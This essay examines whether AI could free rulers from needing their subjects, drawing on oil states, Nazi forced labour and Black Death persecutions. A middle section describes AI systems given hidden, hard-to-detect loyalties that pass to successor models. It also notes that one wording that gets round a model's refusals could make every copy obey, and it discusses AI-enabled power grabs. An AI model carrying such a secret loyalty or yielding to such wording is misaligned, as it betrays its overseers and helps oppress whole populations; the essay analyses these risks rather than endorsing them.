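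The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A supplier can switch off a rented model overnight, but a ruler who already has chips can use them until they wear out, running a model that anyone can download. An embargo would therefore immediately hurt a ruler who rents, but would take some years to hurt one with a stockpile of chips.

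Foreign guards also appeal to rulers because they have no relatives among the people they may be ordered to suppress. Gunitsky notes that Byzantine emperors kept the Varangian Guard, recruited from abroad, and that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. A later section on outside pressure considers whether the guards' home governments would use their hold over a ruler to protect the ruler's subjects.

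Gunitsky and Schneier make a good case that automation would not make a dictator safe, but their argument is much less reassuring for everyone else. The Kremlin, for example, gave its cheap mortgages to programmers and sent other men to the front. In selectorate theory's terms, the engineers would join the winning coalition and the officials replaced by automation would leave it, so fewer people would have a claim on the ruler. Ordinary people would gain if the engineers sympathised with them and tampered with the list of people to arrest, but engineers could just as easily take money to add names to it. Ordinary people might also gain a little because a country that wants good engineers has to teach mathematics to a great many children, though a rich ruler could recruit engineers abroad instead.

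The examples also don't prove that engineers would have this power. Russian banks, factories and phone networks needed programmers in 2022 regardless of the Kremlin's plans for AI, so the Kremlin's generosity to them shows the value of scarce specialists in general. The story of the delayed alerts is conjecture. A careful ruler could employ rival teams of engineers to inspect each other's work, as dictators have long used one security service to watch another.

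### If AI can maintain itself

The argument also holds only as long as AI systems need people to run them. Gunitsky writes that they do not run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", but adds that a prominent AI researcher told him in the summer of 2026 that they soon would. If AI could find and fix its own faults, retrain itself and check the results, the ruler would no longer need the engineers for any of the work that gives them power.

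The ruler would still have to trust the AI, and could judge its work no better than the engineers' work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An engineer who expected to lose his job to the next version could make it loyal to himself or to a foreign government, and if that version trained its successors, they might inherit the loyalty. The ruler could then still be controlled by the people AI had replaced. Davidson and colleagues also warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. This would be worse for the subjects, because nobody would be left to disobey the ruler's orders.

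Software that maintains itself would still need electricity, cooling and new chips. Until robots could run power stations and chip factories, people would have to run them, many of them in other countries. Rulers would therefore stop depending on the people who maintain their AI before they stopped depending on the workers who supply its power and chips.

### Could AI systems refuse?

An AI system might itself refuse an order, as a soldier might, and some developers want this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have traditionally needed to seize power. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, rules out using them for genocide, torture,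 forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance. Davidson and colleagues propose rules for the legitimate use of AI, with technical measures to enforce them.

A ruler whose police and ministries ran on such systems would depend on their cooperation much as earlier rulers depended on officials. This would be a new check on the ruler, and possibly a strong one, because a machine has no family to threaten and no pension to lose. But soldiers decide separately, or at least in separate units, while copies of one model are likely to decide alike. Replacing a hundred soldiers with a hundred copies would therefore be closer to reducing *n* to one in the calculation above. Every copy would refuse if the model reliably refused such orders, but anyone who found a wording that got round its objections could make them all obey.

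"Unlawful" is a weak standard where the ruler makes the law. A dictator can issue a decree that legalizes interning a minority, and an AI system that refused only unlawful orders would carry out the internment. The standard in Anthropic's document is meant to avoid this by including legitimacy, which depends partly on whether someone gained power by a fair process and remains answerable to courts and elections. The system would have far more to judge under this standard, and a ruler would object to it more.

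A ruler may also be able to get around the refusals a developer intends. A government that rents a model gets its refusals too, but one with its own engineers can train a model without them or retrain one it has downloaded. Military customers may ask for versions with fewer restrictions. Refusal therefore mostly makes the ruler dependent on the developer, and only while the ruler has no equally capable system that obeys. Published intentions also don't guarantee that a model will behave as its developer hopes.

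Even a model that always refused forbidden orders would protect people better from cruelty than from neglect. Nearly all the acts that OpenAI's list rules out are ones that somebody has to order and carry out. If a finance ministry lets the budget for rural clinics lapse, it gives no order that the model would classify as a crime.

### Estimates of extreme independence

The most specific recent forecast of where this could lead comes from the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Such control would be an enormous change from today, when no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent (80,000 Hours, *Extreme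 power concentration*).

Routes in which a head of government takes part make up over half of that figure. In the likeliest two, either a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with one of the top AI companies. Routes in which company leaders act alone add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

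The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance of both would put the chance of reaching this outcome by these routes at about 14 per cent. The ranges are wide, and nonplus explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The estimates are useful for comparing the routes, but much less useful for measuring how likely the outcome is.

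The second assumption removes two of the obstacles discussed above. If AI does what its controllers intend, it has no secret loyalty to someone else, and it refuses an order only if its controllers want it to. The forecast therefore concerns a world in which the rulers are almost completely independent of other people. It also covers only who would be in control, not how they would treat everyone else. Twenty people who ruled the world might look after everyone else generously or let them starve, and the 23 per cent includes both possibilities.

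### Partial and complete independence

A partly independent ruler can do without most people, or can meet one need without them, but some people could still stop the government from working by refusing to cooperate. A ruler is completely independent when nobody's refusal would stop it. Every ruler in 2026 was at most partly independent, but the scenarios in which subjects have no leverage left assume nearly complete independence.

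Forecasts that confuse the two can overstate or understate how independent a ruler will be of the people. The Emirates' plan to hand half of government operations to AI concerns administration and leaves revenue and force as they were, so it doesn't show that the government will soon have no reason to care about anyone. And even if dictators always need engineers, ordinary people may still lose their protection, because the engineers may be well-paid foreigners who have never met them.

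Partial independence can also be worse for some people than either extreme, as the decision model in the previous section shows. Suppose the ruler has a little more regard for the same farm worker (*R* = 2.5), enough to treat him decently before AI. AI first makes violence easier, which lowers *K* and *G* to 1 as before, and only later replaces the worker's labor.

| Stage | Provide | Exploit | Neglect | Kill or expel | Ruler's choice |
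|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.5 | 6 | −2 | −6.5 | Provide |
| Violence becomes cheaper | 6.5 | 7 | −2 | −2.5 | Exploit |
| AI also replaces his work | −3.5 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | Neglect |

The worker goes from a decent life to forced labour and then to neglect. If AI had replaced his work first, while violence was still expensive, the ruler would have gone straight from providing for him to neglecting him. A forecast that compared only the beginning and the end would miss the forced labour, which could last for decades.

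Developments up to late 2026 fit the order in the table better than the reverse, since governments have already made surveillance cheaper while they still need most people's work and taxes. But arrests and guard duty still require people, so the cost of coercion has fallen less than the cost of surveillance. Partial independence may not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect that competition will push decision-makers at every level to use fewer people and will displace those who resist. Dictators still have one reason to resist, since they need people to monitor the engineers.

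## Comparing with rulers who lived on oil

Rulers who live on oil are the usual comparison for rulers who might live on AI, because they already get large revenues without taxing their people. An oil industry employs few workers for the money it earns, and a government can hire many of them from abroad. Oil states are also convenient to study because dozens of countries have produced oil for decades, and geology largely determines which countries have it, so its presence isn't simply a symptom of bad government. Researchers usually measure oil income as rents, the value of the oil a country produces minus the cost of extracting it.

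As Drago and Laine point out, an oil ruler still needs soldiers and officials, so the comparison mainly tests whether rulers who don't need people's money treat them worse. Political scientists have made opposite predictions about this, as Eibl and Hertog (2023) explain in *From Rents to Welfare*. Formal models of oil states, including selectorate theory, predict neglect, because rulers gain little from a healthy and educated workforce and have reason to fear educated opponents. Rentier state theory, which grew largely out of research on the Middle East, predicts that rulers will spend heavily on welfare to keep people quiet.

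### Repression

Repression costs a ruler tax revenue, because people who are dead or in prison pay no tax and those who see what happened to them become less willing to pay. A ruler with oil can ignore both losses. DeMeritt and Young (2013) used this reasoning in *A political economy of human rights* to predict that oil states would abuse their citizens more than other states, and tested the prediction on 141 countries between 1977 and 1999.

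Their main measure was an index that scores governments every year on extrajudicial killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They arranged it so that 0 is best and 8 is worst. They measured oil by whether fuel brought in more than a third of a country's export revenue, and also by oil and gas rents per head. They controlled for a country's level of democracy, income per head, population, wars, violent dissent, mountainous terrain, how insecure its leader was, and how repressive the country had been the year before.

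The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in an otherwise average country's chance of getting each score.

| Score | Oil exporter instead of non-exporter | Highest rents per head instead of lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least abuse) | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −5.8 | −20.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
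| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 (most abuse) | +0.1 | +3.7 |

Exporting oil therefore makes a country about 12 percentage points less likely to get one of the three best scores. The changes in the second column are much larger, but they are between the two extremes of the data, and hardly any country moves from one to the other.

Oil exports had very little effect on the worst scores. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers avoid severe repression because it provokes dissent later, which oil does not protect them from. If so, a ruler whose AI could deal with the dissent would have less reason to hold back. But the small effect may also come from the statistical method. The model estimates how far an average country would move up or down the scale, and an average country starts some way from the worst scores, so the effect on those scores was bound to be the smallest.

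The result for oil exporters held up in many checks, including one for whether the Middle East and North Africa alone produced it. With that region accounted for, the result for rents remained statistically significant on only one of the three measures of repression that DeMeritt and Young used. Exporters were also more likely to commit all four kinds of abuse, whereas higher rents were associated with more killing and torture but not clearly with more disappearances or political prisoners.

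A more serious weakness is that the study has no country fixed effects, which control for whatever stays the same about a country over time. Without them, the estimates mostly compare oil states with other states, rather than each state with itself before and after it had oil. The results would look much the same if oil had no effect but happened to lie in countries with a long history of violent government.

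The study also can't show that rulers with oil repress more because they depend less on taxes. Oil money pays for more police and makes power more valuable, so rulers may fight harder to hold on to it. Both effects would increase repression even if rulers never thought about taxpayers. DeMeritt and Young also acknowledge exceptions. China's government depended on revenue from its citizens in 1989 but still crushed that year's protests, while Saudi Arabia had oil and shared some of the money. The two researchers suspect that population matters, since a ruler can buy off 27 million people more easily than 1.3 billion.

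### Mass killing

Oil could also change what a ruler gains by killing people. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a country with two groups, one of which controls the government. The governing group taxes everybody, collects the oil revenue and divides the total, but has to give the other group a minimum share that rises with that group's size. Killing the other group's members or driving them out leaves the governing group a larger share, but the dead and the exiled no longer pay taxes.

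The 2010 version of *Strategic Mass Killings* contains the trade-off in its simplest form. Let *P* be the country's population, *m* the size of the group out of power and *k* the number of its members whom the government kills. Each person produces *b*, the tax rate is *t*, and oil brings in *E*. The governing group then receives public money worth

*[1 − λ(m − k)/(P − k)] × [tb(P − k) + E]*

The first bracket is the governing group's share, and the second is the total to be shared. Each death raises the first and lowers the second. The number *λ*, from 0 to 1, measures how fairly the government has to treat the group out of power. At 1, each group gets public money in proportion to its numbers, and at 0 the group out of power gets nothing. Fear of a future rebellion, democratic commitments and pressure from foreign governments all raise *λ*.

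To see how oil changes the result, suppose the governing group has 60 members and the other group has 40, each person produces 1 unit and pays a fifth of it in tax, and *λ* is 0.5.

| Oil revenue | Governing group's public money if it kills nobody | If it kills the whole other group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 32 | 32 |
| 80 | 80 | 92 |

Without oil, the governing group loses from the killing. It breaks even when oil supplies half of the state's revenue, and gains when oil supplies more. In general, the group can gain from killing only if *λ* is greater than the fraction of public revenue that comes from taxes.

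The model also implies that governments kill either nobody or as many people as they can. With oil revenue of 25, for example, killing ten people would reduce the governing group's money from 36 to 35.8, but killing all 40 would raise it to 37. The government would break even at 25 deaths, so it would kill nobody if it expected foreign troops to stop it before then.

A more disturbing implication is that foreign pressure to treat a minority better can make a massacre more profitable, because each member then has a claim on more money. If the government could give the minority almost nothing, it would have little to gain from killing them. Esteban and colleagues see some of this in Darfur, where militias backed by the Sudanese government began mass killings in 2003. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections,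 and most people's work produced little. But there was also a rebellion in Darfur, so we can't tell from this case how much greed for oil revenue drove the killings and how much fear did.

AI revenue would count as *E* in this model, because Esteban and colleagues define it as all public revenue that needs little labour. AI could also reduce *b* by making people's work less valuable. If their work became worthless, the governing group would lose nothing by killing them and would gain whenever it had to share anything. But if AI also ended the danger of rebellion, and nobody else insisted on fairness, *λ* would fall to zero. The governing group could then keep all the money without killing anybody, and the other group would be left to fend for itself. In the earlier decision model, the victims' share of public money would be part of *L*, the resources that killing frees. Killing people would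 not free any of this money if the ruler already gave them none.

The model leaves out hatred and pity. It also assumes that a government loses only tax revenue when it kills people, though Esteban and colleagues report that including other losses would not change their general results. The model therefore applies best to governments that consider only money, and whether real governments behave this way is an empirical question.

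The published study finds that oil, gas and diamonds are associated with a higher risk of mass killing, whether it compares countries or ethnic groups. The 2010 version also cites a study by Querido in which natural resources seem to increase the risk in Africa.

Other researchers have not found the link consistently. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) surveys the statistical studies. Besançon found some evidence that income from natural resources raises the risk of genocide, but Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant relationship. Hoeffler describes all such findings as correlations, not causes, because few of the studies deal with the possibility that violence changes a country's economy.

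Evidence about armed groups fits the dependence argument better. Hoeffler cites Jeremy Weinstein's research on rebels, which suggests that those with foreign sponsors or income from natural resources rely less on local people and are more likely to abuse them. She also notes that about 93 per cent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during civil wars. Oil may make killing more profitable, but governments have seldom committed mass atrocities without a war. If AI made rebellion impossible, it would remove the usual occasion for mass killing, though it would also remove the economic reason to spare people.

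### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two small oil states, show how differently rulers with the same kind of income can behave. Each country had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when an autocrat took power in each and went on to rule for decades.

In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years and was still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Eibl and Hertog give child mortality for Oman but infant mortality for Equatorial Guinea. If they mean the usual age groups, the real gap is wider than these figures show, because child mortality also includes deaths after the first birthday. Equatorial Guinea had hardly any state institutions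 outside the security services, and the president's small entourage kept the oil money.

Oman's government was not always generous. Under Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, the 1968 budget allocated 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. Said hated debt and distrusted schools. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

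A revolt had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. Its leaders became openly Marxist in 1968 and set out to liberate the whole country, and many of their followers were angry that Oman stayed poor while neighbouring states grew richer. A second movement began organising young people in the rest of Oman in 1969 and later attacked the armed forces there. Said's son Qaboos then deposed him in July 1970 with British support.

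Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Total public spending more than doubled by 1971 and grew by another 70 per cent in 1972. He could fund both clinics and soldiers. In 1975 he still devoted 45 per cent of a far larger budget to defence and security, and by 1976 the army had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

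Eibl and Hertog use British diplomatic records to argue that fear of revolution explains the change. The records show that Qaboos and the British both saw development as a way to prevent one. But Said had faced much the same rebellion, with growing oil revenue, and had not changed his mind. The threat led to welfare only when a ruler with different beliefs took over, though it also helped bring him to power. A ruler with Said's beliefs and better protection against coups might have stayed in power. Oman is also an unusual case because British advisers had great influence there.

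### When oil rulers pay for welfare

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog used a worldwide database that rates how active "anti-system" movements are in each country. These movements have mass support, work outside normal elections and want to change the political system fundamentally. Eibl and Hertog counted a movement as a serious threat if it scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted regional independence or autonomy. This distinction matters because a ruler can try to win over supporters of a revolution with services such as clinics, but separatists usually want to govern themselves.

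They classed countries with at least $500 of oil rents per head as oil-rich. For each oil state that faced a threat, they estimated how its schools and health care would have developed without it. They based the estimate on trends in oil states that faced no such threat, combined to match the threatened state's record before the movement appeared. They then tracked the difference between the estimate and the real outcome for 15 years.

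Where a movement threatened to take over the central government, oil states ended up with more equal access to health care and schooling, and secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement where the movement was separatist, or in countries without oil. They explain that a poor ruler who has to pay for more soldiers cannot also afford more clinics, while a ruler with oil can afford both.

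Repression increased after every type of threat, in countries with and without oil. An oil ruler facing a threat was therefore likely to both build more schools and arrest more people, so looking only at welfare spending would give too favourable an impression.

A second method, with country fixed effects, gave broadly the same results. The results also held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa, but they did not extend to countries that relied on other minerals or foreign aid, where the sums were much smaller. Only left-wing movements clearly had the effect, perhaps because they were the ones that demanded redistribution. There were too few religious or fascist movements to tell whether they had it too.

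Few oil states faced such movements, so a handful of countries can affect the estimates. The health measure is a rating of how many people lack access to care, not a count of deaths. Movements also do not appear at random. Bad government may provoke them, although Eibl and Hertog point out that this would make later improvements harder to find. They compare oil states with each other, so their results don't show whether oil rulers who face no threat do less for their people than rulers who live on taxes.

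### If AI removed the threat

The finding implies that rulers spend oil money on welfare when they fear their people. AI might give a ruler similar money while removing that fear, so the ruler might spend less on welfare. Eibl and Hertog explain that rulers do not rely on repression alone because it can fail, either when soldiers defect or when the fighting spreads. Machines that reliably obeyed would make defection much less likely and might keep the fighting from spreading. Xu similarly found that Chinese counties spent less on welfare once they had better surveillance, though Xu excluded states that live on natural resources.

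A ruler who had never provided welfare would then have one less reason to start. But most people live in countries that already have schools, clinics or pensions, so it matters more to them whether welfare lasts once the threat has gone. It lasted in Oman, where the left-wing movements had practically disappeared by the late 1970s but the government was still providing generous public services more than forty years later.

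Eibl and Hertog give two reasons why welfare tends to last. One is lock-in, meaning that a welfare system is hard to take apart once it is built. Teachers and doctors want to keep their jobs, for example, and families plan around free schools. The other is that cutting welfare gives opponents something to unite around. This second reason still depends on fear, since a ruler who cuts benefits risks recreating the movement that those benefits were meant to prevent. Omani welfare continued after one rebellion ended, but its rulers could still face another, which would no longer be possible if they were completely independent of their subjects.

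Lock-in might also weaken, because if AI did the work of teachers, doctors and officials, fewer people with any influence would lose their jobs when a government closed a clinic. But a welfare system can continue by default until a ruler decides to cut it, and AI might make it much cheaper to run. A ruler's sense of duty may also have kept Omani welfare going. Oman's record doesn't show which of these mattered most, so it supports only the conclusion that welfare can outlive the threat that produced it by several decades.

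### Two ways to measure what oil does to health

Most statistical studies find that oil and other resources are associated with worse welfare, including less spending on health and education, more deaths of children under five and lower enrolment in secondary schools. Eibl and Hertog object that most of these studies control for gross domestic product (GDP) per head, which oil raises. The studies therefore compare an oil state with a country that became equally rich in some other way, but it would be fairer to compare it with the same country without its oil. A few studies that avoid this mistake, including those by Cotet and Tsui and by Pineda and Rodríguez, find that resources improve human development, which covers health and schooling.

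Suppose, with invented numbers, that oil raises a country's income from $10,000 to $20,000 per head and reduces child deaths from 40 to 30 per thousand. If other countries with incomes of $20,000 have 15 deaths per thousand, a study that controls for income will find that oil doubles child deaths, even though it saved ten children in every thousand. The study correctly shows that the country is doing badly for what its ruler can now afford, but the country is still healthier than it was before oil.

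The comparison with equally rich countries is still relevant, because neglect, as defined at the beginning, depends on what the state could do at bearable cost. But the comparison exaggerates neglect. A country that earns $20,000 per head without oil usually does so because its people are already healthy and skilled, whereas a country that strikes oil can become that rich before it has trained many nurses. A fairer test would measure how much of the gap remained after an oil state had had some decades to build hospitals. By 2010 Oman had more than closed the gap with the rest of its region, while Equatorial Guinea still had worse infant mortality than much poorer neighbours.

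The same objection applies to the research on repression, since DeMeritt and Young also held income constant. Richer countries generally repress less. If oil made a country richer and its government somewhat milder as a result, their method would count the harm but not that benefit.

The evidence from oil-funded rulers therefore gives weak support to the prediction that rulers won't neglect subjects they need. Estimates of oil's average effect on health depend on what is compared, and rulers with similar oil incomes have behaved in opposite ways. The evidence is more consistent in linking oil to greater repression, though it may overstate how much harm oil does.

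### How oil differs from AI

Oil is a mild version of what AI might do. Every ruler in these studies could still lose the army's support, and oil leaves most people's work about as useful as before. A farmer in Equatorial Guinea who gets nothing from the state can still grow and sell food, but if AI took over most work, people without land or savings could lose their earnings and public services at the same time.

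Other differences make oil more dangerous than AI. Oil lies under particular places, and the people who live there may be in the way of extracting it. Hoeffler reports that Esteban and colleagues, comparing ethnic groups, found a higher risk of violence where there was oil, diamonds or good soil. A government can put a data centre almost anywhere with enough electricity and cooling, so it would seldom need to clear people from a region to build one. Separatists would also have less to gain from seceding with a data centre, because they could not take its customers or its supply of chips with them.

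A ruler with an oil field controls the source of the money, but most governments would have to rent AI from a foreign company or tax firms that rent it. DeMeritt and Young expected revenue that depends on outsiders, such as aid and loans, to affect repression differently from oil revenue, since the outsiders may punish repression or encourage it. They found that earlier research on such revenue gave mixed results. A government that rents AI may therefore resemble one that relies on aid more than one that relies on oil.

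Oil states also differ from the countries likely to earn the most from AI at first. Many oil states were poor when they found oil, with few schools, weak courts and no free elections. The largest AI revenues are likely to go first to rich countries, several of them democracies with old and expensive welfare systems. Norway may be the closest comparison for those democracies, since it already was one, with a welfare state, when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. But Norway is a single country, and its government still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work.

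## Comparing with people whose labour the state did or did not need

Norway and Equatorial Guinea differ in so many ways besides oil that it is hard to tell why their rulers behaved differently. Another test is to follow one government and see how its treatment of people changed as its need for their work rose or fell. Nazi Germany is the most extreme case, because it ran short of workers during the Second World War while holding millions of people its leaders despised.

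### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and had captured 3.4 million Soviet soldiers by the end of the year. The historian Rolf Keller describes what happened to them in a chapter of *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004). German leaders expected to win within months and then send their own soldiers back to the factories and farms, so they regarded the prisoners as "useless eaters". The labour ministry disagreed, because it expected at least 800,000 vacancies at the end of the year even if Germany won. But Hitler was afraid of having communist agitators inside Germany, and in August he stopped the transports, so only 120,000 prisoners were allowed to work there.

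That month the army set a ration of 2,200 calories a day for prisoners who worked, which was too little to keep them alive for long. Many got at most 700, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Treatment of Soviet POWs*. In many camps the prisoners dug holes for shelter and ate grass and leaves. Almost 5,000 prisoners died every day in October.

By then Germany's plan for a quick victory had failed and its arms factories badly needed men. On 31 October Hitler ordered "extensive use" of Soviet prisoners and accepted that they would have to eat properly to work. On paper, prisoners who worked now got the same rations as those of other nationalities, but with only half the meat and fat. Prisoners who could not work lost all their meat and fat, which Keller calls "essentially a death sentence" for the sick.

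The order came too late for most of the prisoners. Roughly 400,000 died in November and December, a higher daily rate than in October, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*. The city of Bremen received 600 prisoners for construction work in late October, and half were dead by 8 December. Employers lost money even on prisoners who could stand, because the army charged as much for a Soviet prisoner as for a French one, who did five to ten times as much work. The number of Soviet prisoners working in Germany fell from 225,000 in November to 150,000 in February.

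In March 1942 new regulations put the needs of the war economy first, and the prisoners' food began to improve. The table compares deaths before and after. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* puts the totals for the whole war at 5.7 million prisoners and 3.3 million deaths. The second row subtracts the museum's figures for February 1942 from these totals.

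| Period | Prisoners held at some point | Deaths | Share who died | Average deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1941 to February 1942 | 3.3 million | 2.0 million | 61% | about 250,000 |
| February 1942 to May 1945 | about 3.7 million | about 1.3 million | about 35% | about 33,000 |

The need for labour can't explain the whole fall. Winter ended, the weakest men had already died, and the army captured far fewer new prisoners, so the camps were less crowded. Many of the prisoners in the second row also escaped or left the camps to serve as German auxiliaries. The evidence about motive is better. In December 1941 the army high command sent camp commanders and employers a leaflet on restoring the prisoners' health "in the interest of the economy". The leaflet did not increase the ration, but it included instructions to heat the prisoners' quarters, spread the food over the day and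 start weak men on light work. Many recipients ignored this advice because years of propaganda had taught them to see the prisoners as racial enemies.

Hitler changed his policy according to how much labour he believed he needed. Germany was already short of labour in the summer of 1941, and his officials had warned him, but the shortage protected nobody while he expected a quick victory. A ruler who wrongly believed that AI had made people unnecessary could do similar damage, and recognising the mistake later would not bring back the people who had starved.

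Germany's need for the prisoners' labour also protected them much less than the Germans' regard for British and American prisoners protected that group. Only 3.6 per cent of the British and Americans died in German hands, although Germany had no greater need for their work.

Deaths rose again later in the war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor* reports that starvation and disease made death rates soar in 1943 and 1944, but gives no figures. Keller dates the renewed rise to 1944, when the Germans set up special camps in which incurable prisoners were left to die. But StSG's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war*, from the foundation that runs Saxony's memorial sites, says mortality settled at a high level. On any of these accounts, many prisoners were still dying while Germany was using more of them than ever, with about 650,000 at work there in May 1944, compared with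 455,000 in September 1942. Germany needed labour, but that gave it little reason to care for prisoners who could no longer work, such as coal miners disabled by tuberculosis.

### Jews during the same shortage

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had planned to build an industrial empire using the labour of Soviet prisoners. But of the 10,000 sent to Auschwitz in October and November 1941, only 945 were alive the following March. In January 1942 Himmler told the head of the concentration camps to expect more than 100,000 Jewish men and up to 50,000 Jewish women in their place.

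This decision delayed the deaths of some Jews and allowed a few to survive, but it did not slow the killing as a whole. The SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland during 1942 despite the severe labour shortage, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum points out. In November 1943 SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jews in two days at labour camps around Lublin, including many who worked in factories that supplied the German forces. After revolts at other camps, Himmler feared more, so he may have seen these workers as a threat, but he gave up their labour when Germany badly needed it.

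Historians disagree about how far economics shaped the genocide. Ulrich Herbert, in *Labour and Extermination* (1993), gives ideology priority over economic interest. Gerlach (2016), in *Forced labor, German violence and Jews*, rejects the blanket claim that the murder of the Jews defied all economic logic. Both food and labour were scarce, and officials who wanted fewer people to feed had a material reason to kill those who did not work. Buggeln and Wildt (2014), in *Arbeit im Nationalsozialismus*, likewise stress that the ability to work was a matter of life or death for Jews and prisoners of war.

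These views can be reconciled, because usefulness often decided which Jews the SS killed first but seldom whether it would kill them in the end. The SS did not delay killing children and old people. The case therefore counts heavily against the prediction that states spare people whose labour they want. It also shows that it matters who needs the labour, since arms manufacturers and parts of the army wanted to keep Jewish workers but did not control what happened to them.

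### Disabled people in Germany

The Nazi government began killing disabled people before the labour shortage became acute, and it chose its victims partly by their usefulness. From late 1939, hospitals and asylums filled in a form for each patient with details including what work the patient could do. Doctors who had usually never met the patients marked the forms to show who should die. Between January 1940 and August 1941, staff at six killing centres gassed 70,273 people by the own count of the programme, later known as T4. Gerrit Hohendorf and other historians of medicine studied the patients' files and found that the ability to work was the most important factor in who survived.

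The programme's statisticians also calculated how much money the killing saved. They assumed that each patient would have cost 3.50 Reichsmarks a day for another ten years, for a total of about 885 million Reichsmarks. This is the clearest known case of a state weighing people's upkeep against their yield, as the decision model does. But Britain and the United States also had asylums full of people who did no paid work and did not gas them, so uselessness made these people targets only for a government that already believed their lives were worth nothing.

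T4 was officially secret, but families received implausible death notices and people living near the killing centres saw the smoke. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, then invalids, the old and badly wounded soldiers would be next. Three weeks later Hitler ordered an end to the gassing.

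Historians dispute how much the protest mattered, because the programme had already reached its original target of about 70,000 deaths. If it did matter, it was because Hitler needed the patients' brothers at the front and their parents in the factories, even though he did not need the patients themselves. The pensioner with a grandson in the army, in the earlier example, had the same indirect protection. Soviet prisoners had no relatives in Germany to complain for them.

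But the protection was limited. Doctors and nurses kept killing patients with overdoses and starvation diets, which were easier to pass off as natural deaths, and the separate killing of disabled children never stopped. By 1945 the programmes had killed around 250,000 people. Public anger made the killing less visible and perhaps slower. If the German government had not needed the patients' families either, it would have had less reason to hide the killing.

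### Jews in the Black Death

The Black Death makes it possible to compare many towns, whereas one exceptionally murderous government can't show how much it usually matters whether people are needed. The plague killed about 40 per cent of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352, and many Christians believed that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, examined why some towns then massacred or expelled their Jews while others did not. They reasoned that a deadlier plague would make people angrier with the Jews they blamed, but would also damage a town's economy and so make it more dependent on its moneylenders and traders, many of whom were Jews.

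They identified 363 western European towns that had a Jewish community in 1347, and had estimates of plague deaths for 124 of them. Of these 124 towns, 58 persecuted their Jews during the plague. If *m* is the percentage of the town's people who died, the estimated probability of persecution is

*0.83 − 0.009m*

A town that lost 20 per cent of its people had a 65 per cent chance of persecuting its Jews, while one that lost 60 per cent had a 29 per cent chance. The risk rose until deaths reached about 16 per cent of the population, then fell.

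The plague's severity in a town depended largely on chance. Venice lost about 60 per cent of its people and Milan about 15. Before 1347, the towns that would suffer most had been about as likely to persecute Jews as the others, so it is reasonable to think that the death rate itself affected the violence. Jedwab and colleagues think it unlikely that the worst-hit towns saw less violence simply because they had too few healthy people to form a mob, since the result held when they left out towns that had lost at least half their people.

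The harder question is whether the towns held back because they needed Jews. In the 51 towns where Jews lent money, each additional 10 percentage points of deaths lowered the risk of persecution by 14 points, compared with 6 points elsewhere. Jedwab and colleagues take this as evidence that lenders became more valuable as the plague got worse. But the same estimates also imply that moneylending towns started from a much higher risk. The difference between a moneylending town and another town with the same death rate was

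*0.60 − 0.008m*

At a death rate of 40 per cent, a town with Jewish moneylenders was therefore 28 percentage points more likely to persecute its Jews than one without them. Moneylending would have been associated with a lower risk only at death rates above about 75 per cent, which hardly any town reached. The estimates are rough, and other features of these towns may explain the gap, but the estimates don't suggest that being needed as lenders made Jews safer overall.

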